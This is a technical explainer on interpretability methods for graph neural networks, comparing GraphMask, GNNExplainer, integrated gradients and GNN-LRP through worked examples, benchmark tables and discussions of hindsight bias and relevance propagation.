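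They also prove that when a positive prediction depends only on the presence of some pattern, every trivial explanation is a prime implicant. The smallest subgraph is therefore a more reasonable explanation for a network that detects a chemical group than for one that counts or compares. But if a molecule contains the group twice, the smallest subgraph includes only one copy, and deleting that copy leaves the prediction unchanged.

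### How the methods compare on the star task

Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured how well six methods recover the five-edge kind of ground truth. They adapted two of these methods, integrated gradients and the information bottleneck, from outside graph learning. Integrated gradients scales the messages from zero up to full strength and accumulates the gradient of the output along the way. The information bottleneck mixes random noise into the messages and learns which messages can be made noisy without changing the output.

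| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask without amortisation | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

GNNExplainer scores almost exactly the same as erasure search. Its soft masks only approximate a search over subsets, but the approximation works well here. The problem is the goal of finding the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

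The two versions of GraphMask share an objective and a type of gate, so amortisation accounts for the rise in F1 from 41.2 to 99.4.

A method can avoid the bias without amortisation, and amortisation alone does not guarantee a good score. Integrated gradients reaches a recall of 93.5 without amortisation because it does not reward small explanations. The information bottleneck in this experiment was amortised, using a shared network to predict the noise from the same inputs as GraphMask's gates, but it scored only 52.6.

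Three of the baselines needed a threshold to turn their scores into a set of edges. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation graphs, which requires knowing the ground truth. Integrated gradients' scores varied so much with the number of edges that no single threshold worked for every graph. Someone explaining a real network would have no ground truth for choosing a threshold, so 90.8 overstates how well the method would do in practice.

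### Why a shared gate function resists the bias

Without amortisation, each edge has its own adjustable gate, so the optimisation can keep one x edge and close the other two. The shared gate network cannot do this in the star task. Every node starts with the same vector, which encodes only the query, and each message depends only on that vector and the colour of the edge. The gate network therefore receives the same input for all three x edges and must produce the same output for each.

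The gate network cannot drop the y edges either. The gates depend on what the graph neural network has computed before the central node sums its messages, so they cannot use the edge counts. For a given query, the gate network must therefore treat each colour the same way in every graph. Keeping only x edges would preserve the correct yes for a graph with three x edges and two y edges, but it would turn the correct no into a yes for a graph with two x edges and three y edges. To preserve both answers with the fewest edges, the gate network must keep the two colours in the query and drop the rest.

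Training the gate network on many graphs would not be enough if it could also use the final result. If it received the central node's final vector, as PGExplainer's network does, it could keep the x edges whenever the answer was yes and close every gate whenever the answer was no. This would reproduce every prediction, but the explanation would contain three of the five edges for a yes and none for a no.

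A shared selector can fail more badly if the predictor is trained alongside it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested L2X, a method that trains one network to select input features and another to predict from the selection. When the selector could choose only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified the digit with 96% accuracy. The selector had classified the image itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. GraphMask prevents this by freezing the GNN, so the GNN can't learn to decode the selector's choices.

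Amortisation probably gives less protection on other tasks than on the star task. In most networks, edges of the same type carry different messages, so a shared gate network could learn to keep one edge and close another that the GNN used just as much. In a deep network, node vectors in the upper layers may also contain most of the answer already, so a gate there can depend on the outcome without access to later layers.

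### Is the stated ground truth correct?

Schlichtkrull and colleagues infer the ground truth from the network's perfect accuracy. They argue that the network must count every x edge and every y edge, and that no other edge should affect the result. But different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so perfect accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses.

A network could find the number of y edges by counting all the edges and subtracting those that are not y, which in the example gives 8 − 6 = 2. The three edges of other colours are counted in both totals, so the network uses all eight edges even though those three cancel out. The network in the experiment could have learned this method, because a message can depend on both the colour and the query.

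GraphMask could give this network the same mask as one that counts x and y directly. If the baseline message also adds 1 to both totals, replacing the message on an edge of another colour changes nothing, and the gate can close. The mask would then match the stated ground truth perfectly while omitting three edges that the network counted. The F1 of 99.4 is good evidence that GraphMask finds the messages whose content affects the output. It is weaker evidence about how the network does the counting. (The wider problem of deriving a ground truth from the task comes up again with planted patterns.)

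Other small networks show that this worry is realistic. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied transformers that report how often each item occurs in a sequence, and constructed two solutions with perfect accuracy. One compares an item with the others and counts the matches. The other tallies every item in the alphabet, then looks up the count it needs. Trained transformers resembled one or the other, depending on their architecture. A GNN that used the second strategy would tally every colour in the star, including those outside the query.

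Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations inside a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested its subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each had more than 500 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. In their experiments, choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

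The DiffMask paper has a version of the star task with better evidence for its ground truth. De Cao and colleagues trained a network to decide whether one digit occurs more often than another in a sequence, and erasure search again kept a single digit. When they restricted the network's hidden states to two dimensions and plotted them, a straight line separated the two digits being compared from all the others. They concluded that the first layer filters the digits and the next one counts them. DiffMask's average divergence from the ground truth based on this conclusion was 0.00, against 0.27 for exact erasure. The plot shows that the network separates the relevant digits before it counts, but the claim that it then ignores the rest is still an inference from its accuracy.

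A similar check on the star network would be easy. Its messages depend only on the colour and the query, so five colours give just 125 possible messages. If the messages from colours outside the query are always zero, the network cannot be counting those colours. The code released by Schlichtkrull and colleagues runs the star task by default, so anyone can train the network and check its messages.

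### A question-answering network

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also applied GraphMask to two language-processing systems, for which no ground truth exists. The first, from De Cao, Aziz and Titov's *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018), answers questions that require several documents. For instance, to find the country of the park Thorildsplan, it has to combine a document that places the park in Stockholm with another that describes Stockholm as the capital of Sweden.

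Each node is a mention of a candidate answer or of the subject of the question. The graph has four types of edge:

- **Match** edges connect mentions with identical wording.
- **Document** edges connect mentions in the same document.
- **Coreference** edges connect mentions that a separate program judges to refer to the same thing.
- **Complement** edges connect all the remaining pairs.

The network passes messages over these edges in three layers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues analysed a version that represents words by GloVe vectors, which don't change with context. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%, though individual answers may still have changed.

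The methods identify different layers as important. For each method, the table shows the share of kept edges or of total attribution in each layer. The last row shows the accuracy after removing all the edges in that layer.

| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| GraphMask without amortisation | 0.4% | 8.6% | 91.0% |
| GNNExplainer | 4.3% | 11.9% | 83.8% |
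| Integrated gradients | 11.3% | 33.0% | 55.7% |
| Accuracy without the layer's edges | 33.1% | 41.6% | 52.0% |

Removing the bottom layer's edges lowers performance by about 26 points, while removing the top layer's lowers it by 7. Only GraphMask with amortisation ranks the layers in this order. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that most of GNNExplainer's masks kept only top-layer edges pointing at the predicted answer. This is another case of hindsight bias, since those few edges are enough to reproduce the answer once it is known. Erasure search on text has the same fault. In the DiffMask paper, it reduced a question and a passage about the Super Bowl to little more than the answer.

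Integrated gradients instead goes wrong by underestimating the importance of the early layers. As it scales the messages up from zero, information from distant nodes has to pass through several weakened edges.

The layer-removal figures support GraphMask, but they are a rough standard. Accuracy is 45.2% after removing every edge that GraphMask kept, across all layers, but only 33.1% after removing the bottom layer alone. Part of that 26-point loss therefore probably comes from giving the upper layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The number of edges a network uses in a layer also need not be proportional to the layer's importance.

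### Coreference edges and rejected answers

De Cao, Aziz and Titov had already tested the edge types by training the network without each of them. Leaving out coreference edges lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 64.8% on the validation set but raised it from 66.4% to 67.6% on the test set. They concluded that these edges contribute little.

GraphMask gives a somewhat different result. It keeps coreference edges only in the bottom of the three layers, where they make up 4.4% of all the edges it keeps. Only 2.3% of the coreference edges it keeps connect mentions that a match edge also connects, compared with 32.4% of all coreference edges in the dataset. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the network relies on coreference in the harder cases, where the mentions are worded differently.

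The two results are compatible. De Cao and colleagues trained a network without coreference edges. Such a network can learn to get the same information elsewhere, so their test measured whether the edges are needed for good accuracy. GraphMask leaves the trained network unchanged and tests whether it uses the edges. The networks also differed. The earlier test used ELMo, which represents each word in its context, whereas the GloVe version has no access to the surrounding text and may depend more on the graph.

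Complement edges make up 73.5% of the graph. GraphMask keeps many of them in the bottom layer, where they account for 31.9% of all kept edges, and none in the layers above. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the network uses them once, to collect context from all the mentions, before using more specific connections. Consistent with this, most of the paths that GraphMask keeps start with a complement edge, followed by one or two match or document edges.

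The kept edges also carry evidence about answers that the network rejects. They connect the question's subject to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2%. The network needs the edges for rejected answers to compare the candidates, just as it needs the y edges in the star, but an explanation that only has to reproduce the predicted answer can omit them.

### Semantic role labelling

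The second system, by Marcheggiani and Titov (2017), labels semantic roles; that is, it identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. Its graph is a parse tree, with messages passing in both directions along each edge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues analysed two versions. One runs the sentence through an LSTM, a network that processes words in order, and then applies a single GNN layer. The other has two GNN layers and no LSTM.

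GraphMask kept 4% of the messages in the version with the LSTM, and F1 fell from 87.1 to 86.6. In the version without it, GraphMask kept 16% and F1 fell from 83.8 to 83.1. It is plausible that fewer messages are needed with the LSTM, because the LSTM already carries information along the sentence and less has to pass through the graph.

The kept edges also make linguistic sense. Subject and object edges are the most prominent when the predicate is a verb, and noun-modifier edges are when it is a noun. When a single edge connects the predicate to one of its arguments, GraphMask keeps that edge at least 98% of the time. When a verb's argument is three or more edges away, it keeps none of the edges on the path between them in 79% of cases with the LSTM and 74% without it. In the LSTM version, 88% of the kept edges point to a word that fills a role. These patterns make the masks plausible, but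 they don't show that the masks reflect what this model computes, because a linguist would expect the same patterns from any good system.

### Checks without a ground truth

Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained GraphMask with five random seeds and measured the agreement between the masks with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.65 for question answering, 0.79 for role labelling with the LSTM and 0.74 without it. Given the share of edges kept in each case, these values imply that a message kept in one run has roughly a 74% to 80% chance of being kept in another. The overall patterns are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single edge. High agreement also does not rule out hindsight bias, because an erasure search that always broke ties in the same way would produce the same masks in every run.

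They also removed random portions of the edges that GraphMask had kept.

| Edges remaining | Question answering, accuracy | Role labelling with LSTM, F1 | Role labelling without LSTM, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 59.0 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| All kept edges | 58.6 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| 75% of kept edges | 55.2 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| 50% of kept edges | 52.8 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| 25% of kept edges | 47.7 | 68.9 | 58.9 |
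| None | 45.2 | 63.8 | 56.5 |

Removing the edges GraphMask marks as unnecessary, which make up most of the graph, lowers performance by less than one point, while removing a random quarter of the remaining edges lowers it by 3 to 9 points. The kept edges clearly carry information that the networks need. However, a mask with hindsight bias would also pass this test. In the star, erasure search keeps one x edge, and dropping that edge from the mask changes the answer. The smaller an explanation is, the more each of its edges tends to matter to the output it reproduces.

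The role-labelling network has gates that multiply each message by a learned number between 0 and 1. On development data, these numbers averaged 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.07. To test them as importance scores, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below the average. This removed 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1%, whereas GraphMask had removed at least 84% with almost no loss.

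A message with a low gate value can still be important, because the gate only scales it. A gate of 0.05 on a message of size 20 lets through 1, while a gate of 0.2 on a message of size 2 lets through only 0.4. Dropping the messages instead of replacing them with a baseline may also have caused some of the loss.

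## How is a prediction divided among walks through the graph?

GraphMask finds messages that a network can do without. GNN-LRP keeps every message and divides the output into shares, one for each walk that information can take through the layers. A walk lists one node at the input and one after each layer, so a walk through a two-layer network has three nodes. It can stay at a node or return to one it has left. GNN-LRP computes the shares by working backwards from the output through the frozen network, which requires no training.

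### The output as a polynomial in the edge weights

The idea behind the method is to treat the output as a function of the graph's edges. In the path A–B–C, let $a$ be the weight of the edge between A and B, $c$ the weight of the edge between B and C, and $d$ the weight of each self-connection. All of them equal 1 in the original example. For other values, the two layers produce the output

$$f = 3d^2 + 2ad + 4cd + a^2 + 2c^2 + 3ac$$

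Each term contains two weights because information crosses one connection per layer. The term $3ac$ is the part of the output that needs both edges.

A first-order method scores each weight separately. Gradient times input, for example, multiplies each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. This gives 7 to A–B, 11 to B–C and 12 to the self-connections. The scores add up to 30, twice the output, because every term contains two weights and the method counts it once for each. The joint term adds 3 to each edge's score, but the scores 7 and 11 don't show that part of each depends on the other edge.

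Schnake and colleagues therefore use a higher-order Taylor expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives at a reference point. First-order terms involve one edge each, second-order terms involve two, and so on. Such an expansion generally has terms of many orders and is only an approximation, but Schnake and colleagues prove that for certain networks it is exact and contains only terms whose order equals the number of layers, $T$.

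The proof needs the combine functions and the readout to be piecewise linear and positively homogeneous. A piecewise linear function consists of straight pieces. A function is positively homogeneous if multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Linear layers without biases have both properties, and so do ReLUs, sums, averages and maxima. Since $\Lambda$ enters once per layer, the whole network then satisfies

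$$f(s\Lambda) = s^T f(\Lambda) \quad \text{for all } s > 0$$

In the path, doubling every entry of $\Lambda$ raises the output from 15 to 60.

As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the output is a polynomial in which every term contains $T$ edge weights. Scaling $\Lambda$ by a positive number changes no signs, so the same polynomial holds all the way down towards zero. Schnake and colleagues place the reference point at $s\Lambda$ and let $s$ shrink to zero. If we differentiate fewer than $T$ times, every term still contains at least one edge weight and vanishes at zero. If we differentiate more than $T$ times, no weights remain to differentiate and the result is also zero. That leaves the terms of order $T$:

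$$f(\Lambda) = \sum_{\mathcal{B}} R_{\mathcal{B}}, \qquad R_{\mathcal{B}} = \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_T}{n_{\mathcal{B}}} \cdot \frac{\partial^T f}{\partial \lambda_1\, \partial \lambda_2 \cdots \partial \lambda_T}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is a bag of $T$ edges, in which order doesn't matter and the same edge can appear more than once. Its edges have weights $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_T$. The correction for repeated edges, $n_{\mathcal{B}}$, is the product of the factorials of the number of times each edge occurs. For the bag that contains A–B twice, the second derivative of $a^2$ is 2 and the correction is 2! = 2, so the bag's relevance is 1. The bag with A–B and B–C has relevance 3.

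### From bags of edges to walks

A bag does not record which edge the network used first. To recover the order, Schnake and colleagues give each layer its own copy of $\Lambda$. The copies have equal values but count as separate variables. The joint term of the path then splits in two:

$$3ac = a_1 c_2 + 2\,c_1 a_2$$

The first part is A's value of 1, which moves from A to B in the first layer and from B to C in the second. The other part is C's value of 2, which moves from C to B in the first layer and from B to A in the second.

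The output is linear in each layer's copy, so differentiating twice within one layer gives zero, and every nonzero term has one edge from each layer. These edges must also join end to end. A step from A to B followed by a step from C to C contributes nothing, because a value that has arrived at B cannot leave from C. Each nonzero term is therefore a walk, and a bag's relevance is the sum of the terms for its walks.

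The output of 15 divides among ten walks:

| Walk from A | Relevance | Walk from C | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→A→A | 1 | C→C→C | 2 |
| A→A→B | 1 | C→C→B | 2 |
| A→B→A | 1 | C→B→C | 2 |
| A→B→B | 1 | C→B→B | 2 |
| A→B→C | 1 | C→B→A | 2 |
| **Total** | **5** | **Total** | **10** |

Seven more walks start at B, but their relevance is zero because B's input value is 0. A method that scored only the input values would give A 5, B 0 and C 10. Those scores would leave out the fact that walks passing through or ending at B carry 12 of the total relevance of 15.

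The relevance scores of walks can be summed into coarser explanations. Summing them by first node gives back the scores of 5, 0 and 10. The relevance of a subgraph is the sum over all walks that stay inside it, which is 4 for the subgraph of A and B. The network would also output 4 if the graph contained only these two nodes. The two values match because the example uses plain sums, and they may differ in a network with ReLUs.

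### Nested gradients

Computing $T$-th derivatives directly is impractical for a large network. Schnake and colleagues show that a sequence of first derivatives gives the same walk scores. For a two-layer network with nodes K, L and M at the input, after the first layer and after the second, the steps are

$$R_{LM} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda^\star_{LM}}\, \lambda^\star_{LM}, \qquad R_{KLM} = \frac{\partial R_{LM}}{\partial \lambda^\star_{KL}}\, \lambda^\star_{KL}$$

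The star marks a layer's own copy of the edge weight. The first step applies gradient times input to the connections in the top layer. The second step applies it to the result, using the connections one layer lower.

Three walks in the path end with a step from B to A. After the first layer, B holds 3 and passes it to A, so the first step of the division gives these walks a total relevance of 3. B received 1 from A, 0 from itself and 2 from C, so the second step gives 1 to A→B→A, 0 to B→B→A and 2 to C→B→A.

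Schnake and colleagues call this method GNN-GI, for gradient times input, and use it as a baseline. Its weakness is that gradients in deep networks are noisy. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, each with its own gradient, and in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. A small change to the input can therefore change the gradient a lot while barely changing the output.

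### Propagating relevance instead

GNN-LRP replaces the gradient steps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining ordinary neural networks. In LRP, each neuron $k$ divides its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. The fractions for each $k$ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This is called conservation, and *Peering inside the black box* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to mass flowing through a pipe.

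The sum over $k$ combines all the routes through neuron $j$. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (Esders, Schnake and colleagues, 2024) describes GNN-LRP as the same rule without that sum. Each score keeps the index $k$ and gains another index with every layer, until the indices together identify a walk.

A real node has many neurons, so the rule has to add up the neurons within a node while keeping different nodes apart. For a GCN it is

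$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\; R_{kL\ldots}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $J$, $K$ and $L$ are consecutive nodes of the walk. Neuron $j$ belongs to node $J$ and neuron $k$ to node $K$.
- $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ has already received for the part of the walk from $K$ up to the output. $R_{jKL\ldots}$ is the relevance one step further down.
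- $\lambda_{JK}$ is the entry of $\Lambda$ for the connection from $J$ to $K$.
- $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$.
- $w^{\wedge}_{jk} = w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0, w_{jk})$ is an adjusted weight, where the user chooses $\gamma \ge 0$.
- The denominator adds up the same product over all neurons of all nodes that send messages to $K$.

Summing the relevance over the input neurons of the walk's first node gives the relevance of the walk. With $\gamma = 0$, the rule reproduces GNN-GI.

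*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* writes each step as a matrix of these fractions and the relevance of a walk as a product of such matrices. If no fraction is negative, the product has the same form as the probability that a particle moving randomly backwards from the output takes that walk. If some fractions are negative, the product is calculated the same way but can't be interpreted as a probability.

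*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes walks between nodes from the many walks between single neurons that each one combines. If one neuron at B carries a relevance of 4 along A→B→C and another carries −4, the node walk scores zero. A low score can therefore mean either that little information took this route or that two strong signals cancelled.

The GCN rule uses the entries of $\Lambda$ from the original graph, which include the division by node degrees. In a GCN version of the path, each step between A and B has an entry of 1/√6, so A→B→A has relevance 1/6. Deleting B–C lowers B's degree from 3 to 2, which raises the relevance of A→B→A to 1/4 even though that walk does not use the deleted edge. The walk scores divide the output on the intact graph, so subtracting the scores of the walks through an edge does not always predict the output after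 that edge is deleted.

### The rule for a GIN

In a GIN, the sum over neighbours comes first and the small neural network second. The relevance takes these two stages in reverse:

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j}{z_k}\; \text{LRP}(R_{KL\ldots}, z_k)$$

Here $z_k$ is the entry of the summed vector at node $K$ in the same position as $j$, since the vectors are added entry by entry. The last factor comes from applying ordinary LRP inside the small network, from its output back to $z_k$. The fraction is the share of $z_k$ that came from node $J$.

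Suppose an entry of the sum is 3, with 1 from A and 2 from C, and ordinary LRP gives it a relevance of 6. A then receives 2 and C receives 4. This stage involves no weights, so $\gamma$ affects only the LRP inside the small network.

Schnake and colleagues compute these rules with automatic differentiation, the software that normally computes gradients for training. They rewrite each layer so that its output stays the same but its gradient follows the LRP rule, and they block the gradient at nodes outside the chosen walk. Each walk needs its own forward and backward pass, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth, so scoring them all is slow for large networks.

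### What gamma changes

Gamma increases positive weights before a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two inputs, which contribute 3 and −2. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive contribution doubles to 6, the total becomes 4, and the inputs receive relevances of 6/4 and −2/4.

| γ | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2 | Sum of absolute values |
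|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Very large | close to 1 | close to 0 | close to 1 |

The two shares add up to 1 in every row, but a small $\gamma$ produces larger positive and negative scores that cancel, and this effect compounds over layers. If every neuron in three successive layers had inputs like these, the absolute relevances of all neuron-level walks would sum to 5³ = 125 at $\gamma = 0$ and 2³ = 8 at $\gamma = 1$, for the same net relevance of 1. A larger $\gamma$ therefore makes explanations of deep networks less noisy.

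The drawback is that inhibiting inputs look weaker than they were. The neuron received a negative contribution of −2, two thirds the size of the positive one, but at $\gamma = 3$ the negative share is only a sixth the size of the positive share. At very large $\gamma$ the negative share nearly disappears, so a user could not tell that anything had counted against the prediction. In the path, all weights are positive and $\gamma$ cancels out of the fractions, so the ten walks have the same relevance for any $\gamma$.

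The formula also assumes that activations are not negative. ReLUs guarantee this between layers, but initial node vectors can have negative entries. If both inputs in the example have an activation of −1 and their weights are −3 and 2, their contributions are 3 and −2. Setting $\gamma = 1$ doubles the positive weight, which changes the negative contribution from −2 to −4. The contributions then sum to −1, and dividing by this sum gives shares of −3 and 4, with both signs reversed.

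No theory determines the right value of $\gamma$. Schnake and colleagues set it to 3 for a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, and to 2 and 1 in the two layers of a GIN. Sixt and Landgraf criticise this freedom in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022). They quote a 2019 overview of LRP that advises users to inspect the network's layers and to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. Choosing a setting because people find it clear selects for plausibility, and such a setting need not describe the network more accurately.

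Some networks cannot use the gamma rule. SchNet, which predicts properties of molecules from their atoms and the distances between them, lacks the alternating linear layers and ReLUs that the rule needs. Schnake and colleagues therefore had to use $\gamma = 0$ for SchNet, which makes GNN-LRP and GNN-GI give the same result.

### Relevance from biases and silent neurons

Most trained networks add a constant, called a bias, to each neuron's input. A network with biases is no longer positively homogeneous, so the exact expansion does not apply. If every node in the path adds 1 in each layer, the output rises from 15 to 25, but GNN-GI still gives the same ten walks a total score of 15. The remaining 10 comes from the biases and is not assigned to any walk.

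The GCN rule leaves biases out of its denominator, so its fractions add up to 1 even in a network with biases, and the walks in this example would add up to 25. But conservation holds only because the rule credits A and C with 10 units that would be in the output even if both nodes started at zero. A user has to choose between walk scores that do not add up to the output and scores that do but include amounts the nodes did not supply.

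Schnake and colleagues reduced the problem in their synthetic experiments by constraining the networks' biases to be zero or negative during training. Such a bias can lower an activation but cannot produce one on its own. This constraint cannot be used when explaining a network that someone else has already trained.

Walks also miss the influence of a message that turns a neuron off. Suppose that C starts at −2 instead of 2 and that each layer ends with a ReLU. In the first layer, B receives 1 from A and −2 from C, and the ReLU turns the sum of −1 into 0. The output is 2, all of it from A→A→A and A→A→B. No walk that uses the edge B–C has any relevance, but deleting this edge would let A's value pass through B and raise the output to 4. C's message affected the output by keeping B at 0, and a neuron with value 0 has no relevance to divide. The expansion is still correct, since it describes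 the polynomial that holds while B is off, but deleting the edge moves the network to a different polynomial.

### How well the theory supports the gamma rule

The exact expansion applies to GNN-GI and therefore to GNN-LRP at $\gamma = 0$. With a positive $\gamma$, the walk scores still add up to the output but are no longer the Taylor terms. Conservation alone is a weak guarantee, because giving each of the path's 17 walks a relevance of 15/17 would also satisfy it.

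Schnake and colleagues justify the gamma rule with deep Taylor decomposition, which makes a separate first-order expansion for every neuron. The argument proceeds by induction from the top layer:

1. Assume that the relevance of neuron $k$ equals its activation times a factor, $R_{kL\ldots} = h_k c_{kL\ldots}$, and that the factor barely changes when the activations below it change slightly.
2. Treat the factor as a constant. The relevance is then a rescaled ReLU neuron, and LRP can divide it among the neuron's inputs.
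3. Check that each resulting score again has the form of an activation times a nearly constant factor, so that the next layer can repeat the argument.

The rule divides relevance among individual neurons because of step 3. Schnake and colleagues also derived a version that applies $\gamma$ to each neighbouring node's total contribution, but its scores do not have the required form, so the argument cannot continue to the next layer.

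The approximation is to treat the factor as constant. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues that the factor depends on a neuron's activation only indirectly, through two nested sums that dilute the effect. This argument makes the assumption reasonable but does not limit how large the error can become over many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory has a deeper problem with its root points, the reference inputs from which each expansion measures change. For a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is reliable only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is the same. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to a form of gradient times input, which the theory was supposed to improve on. If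 the root points move with the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation.

They also checked the root points that the standard rules imply, on 1,000 inputs to a small random network with three layers. For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. The network was untrained and was not a GNN, so the experiment says little about how good GNN-LRP's explanations are in practice. It does show that the derivation's assumptions can fail even in a small network. The case for a positive $\gamma$ therefore has to rest on tests of the explanations themselves. (With a positive $\gamma$, the scores can also differ between two networks that compute the same function with different weights.)

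### Attention and normalisation

The expansion treats $\Lambda$ as a given input, but in a graph attention network the edge weights depend on the node vectors through a softmax, which is not piecewise linear. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) analyses gradient times input in such a layer. A node's vector affects the output both as the content of a message and by changing the attention weights. These two effects do not generally add up to the layer's output, so relevance is not conserved.

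Layer normalisation causes a more severe failure. Ali and colleagues show that the relevance below the layer is related to the relevance above it by

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $y$ its output, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance gets through. The reason is that doubling the input leaves the normalised output almost unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero.

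Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants while they compute the explanation. On a graph transformer that classifies images of digits, the summed scores from plain gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the output they should have equalled. With the fix, the sums followed the output closely, and Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining gaps to biases.

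Holding attention constant also means that the walks show what the attention layer passed on, but give no relevance to whatever set the attention weights. In the earlier attention example, where B ends with a value of 1, A's share is 1/3 and C's is 2/3. A's share equals the drop in B's value under message suppression, while structural deletion of the edge leaves B unchanged.

Some later methods also propagate relevance through the softmax. *HiLRP* (2026) tests this on vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, and compares it with keeping the attention weights fixed. Propagating through the softmax with a Taylor expansion kept only 0.29 of the relevance, against 0.82 with fixed attention weights. On one of the models, the Taylor version was still better at placing relevance on the right part of the image, even though it accounted for less of the output.

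### Choosing an output that can be divided

A classifier's probabilities come from a softmax or a sigmoid, which makes them less suitable for dividing among walks, so explanations usually start from the score before that step. For the sentiment network, Schnake and colleagues divided the difference between the positive and negative sentiment scores among the walks, so a walk with positive relevance supports a positive classification over a negative one.

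The dipole moment of a molecule needed more work. It measures how unevenly electric charge is distributed. SchNet computes a vector $\mu$ and outputs its length, $\|\mu(\Lambda)\|$. Length is positively homogeneous, but it is not piecewise linear, and it introduces terms of other orders. Schnake and colleagues replaced it with

$$\left\langle \mu(\Lambda),\; \frac{\mu[\Lambda^\star]}{\|\mu[\Lambda^\star]\|} \right\rangle$$

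Here $\Lambda^\star$ is the actual molecule, and the second vector is the direction of its predicted dipole, held constant. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how far $\mu(\Lambda)$ extends in that direction. For the actual molecule, the result equals the original output, but the last step is now linear.

Suppose one group of walks contributes (3, 0) to the predicted dipole and another contributes (0, 4). The dipole is then (3, 4), which has length 5, whereas the lengths of the two contributions add up to 7. Projecting each contribution onto the fixed direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives the groups 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5. A contribution at right angles to the dipole would receive zero, however large it was.

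## What do relevant walks show in trained models, and how are they found in large ones?

Theory does not settle whether a positive γ is justified, so the evidence has to come from trained networks. Schnake and colleagues tested GNN-LRP with a procedure they call node flipping, which adds or removes whole nodes of a graph. They adapted it from image classification, where researchers alter pixels in order of relevance and observe how the output changes.

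### Adding and removing nodes

The test uses each explanation to estimate how much any subgraph contributes to the output. It sums node scores over the subgraph's nodes, edge scores over its edges, and GNN-LRP's walk scores over all the walks that stay inside the subgraph.

These estimates determine the order in which nodes are added or removed in two tasks. The adding task starts from an empty graph and repeatedly adds the node that gives the largest estimate, so that the output rises quickly. The removing task starts from the full graph and repeatedly removes the node whose absence changes the estimate least, so that the output stays close to its original value for as long as possible. The score for each task is the area under the flipping curve, which is the average output over all steps when adding (higher is better) and the average change in output over all steps when removing (lower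 is better).

In the path A–B–C, the walks give the single nodes A, B and C estimates of 1, 0 and 2, so C is added first. Adding B next raises the estimate to 8, whereas adding A would raise it only to 3, so the order is C, B, A. The outputs after each addition are 2, 8 and 15, which average 8.3. Ranking the nodes by their node scores of 5, 0 and 10 would put A before B. The outputs would then be 2, 3 and 15, which average only 6.7, because A and C cannot exchange information until B is added.

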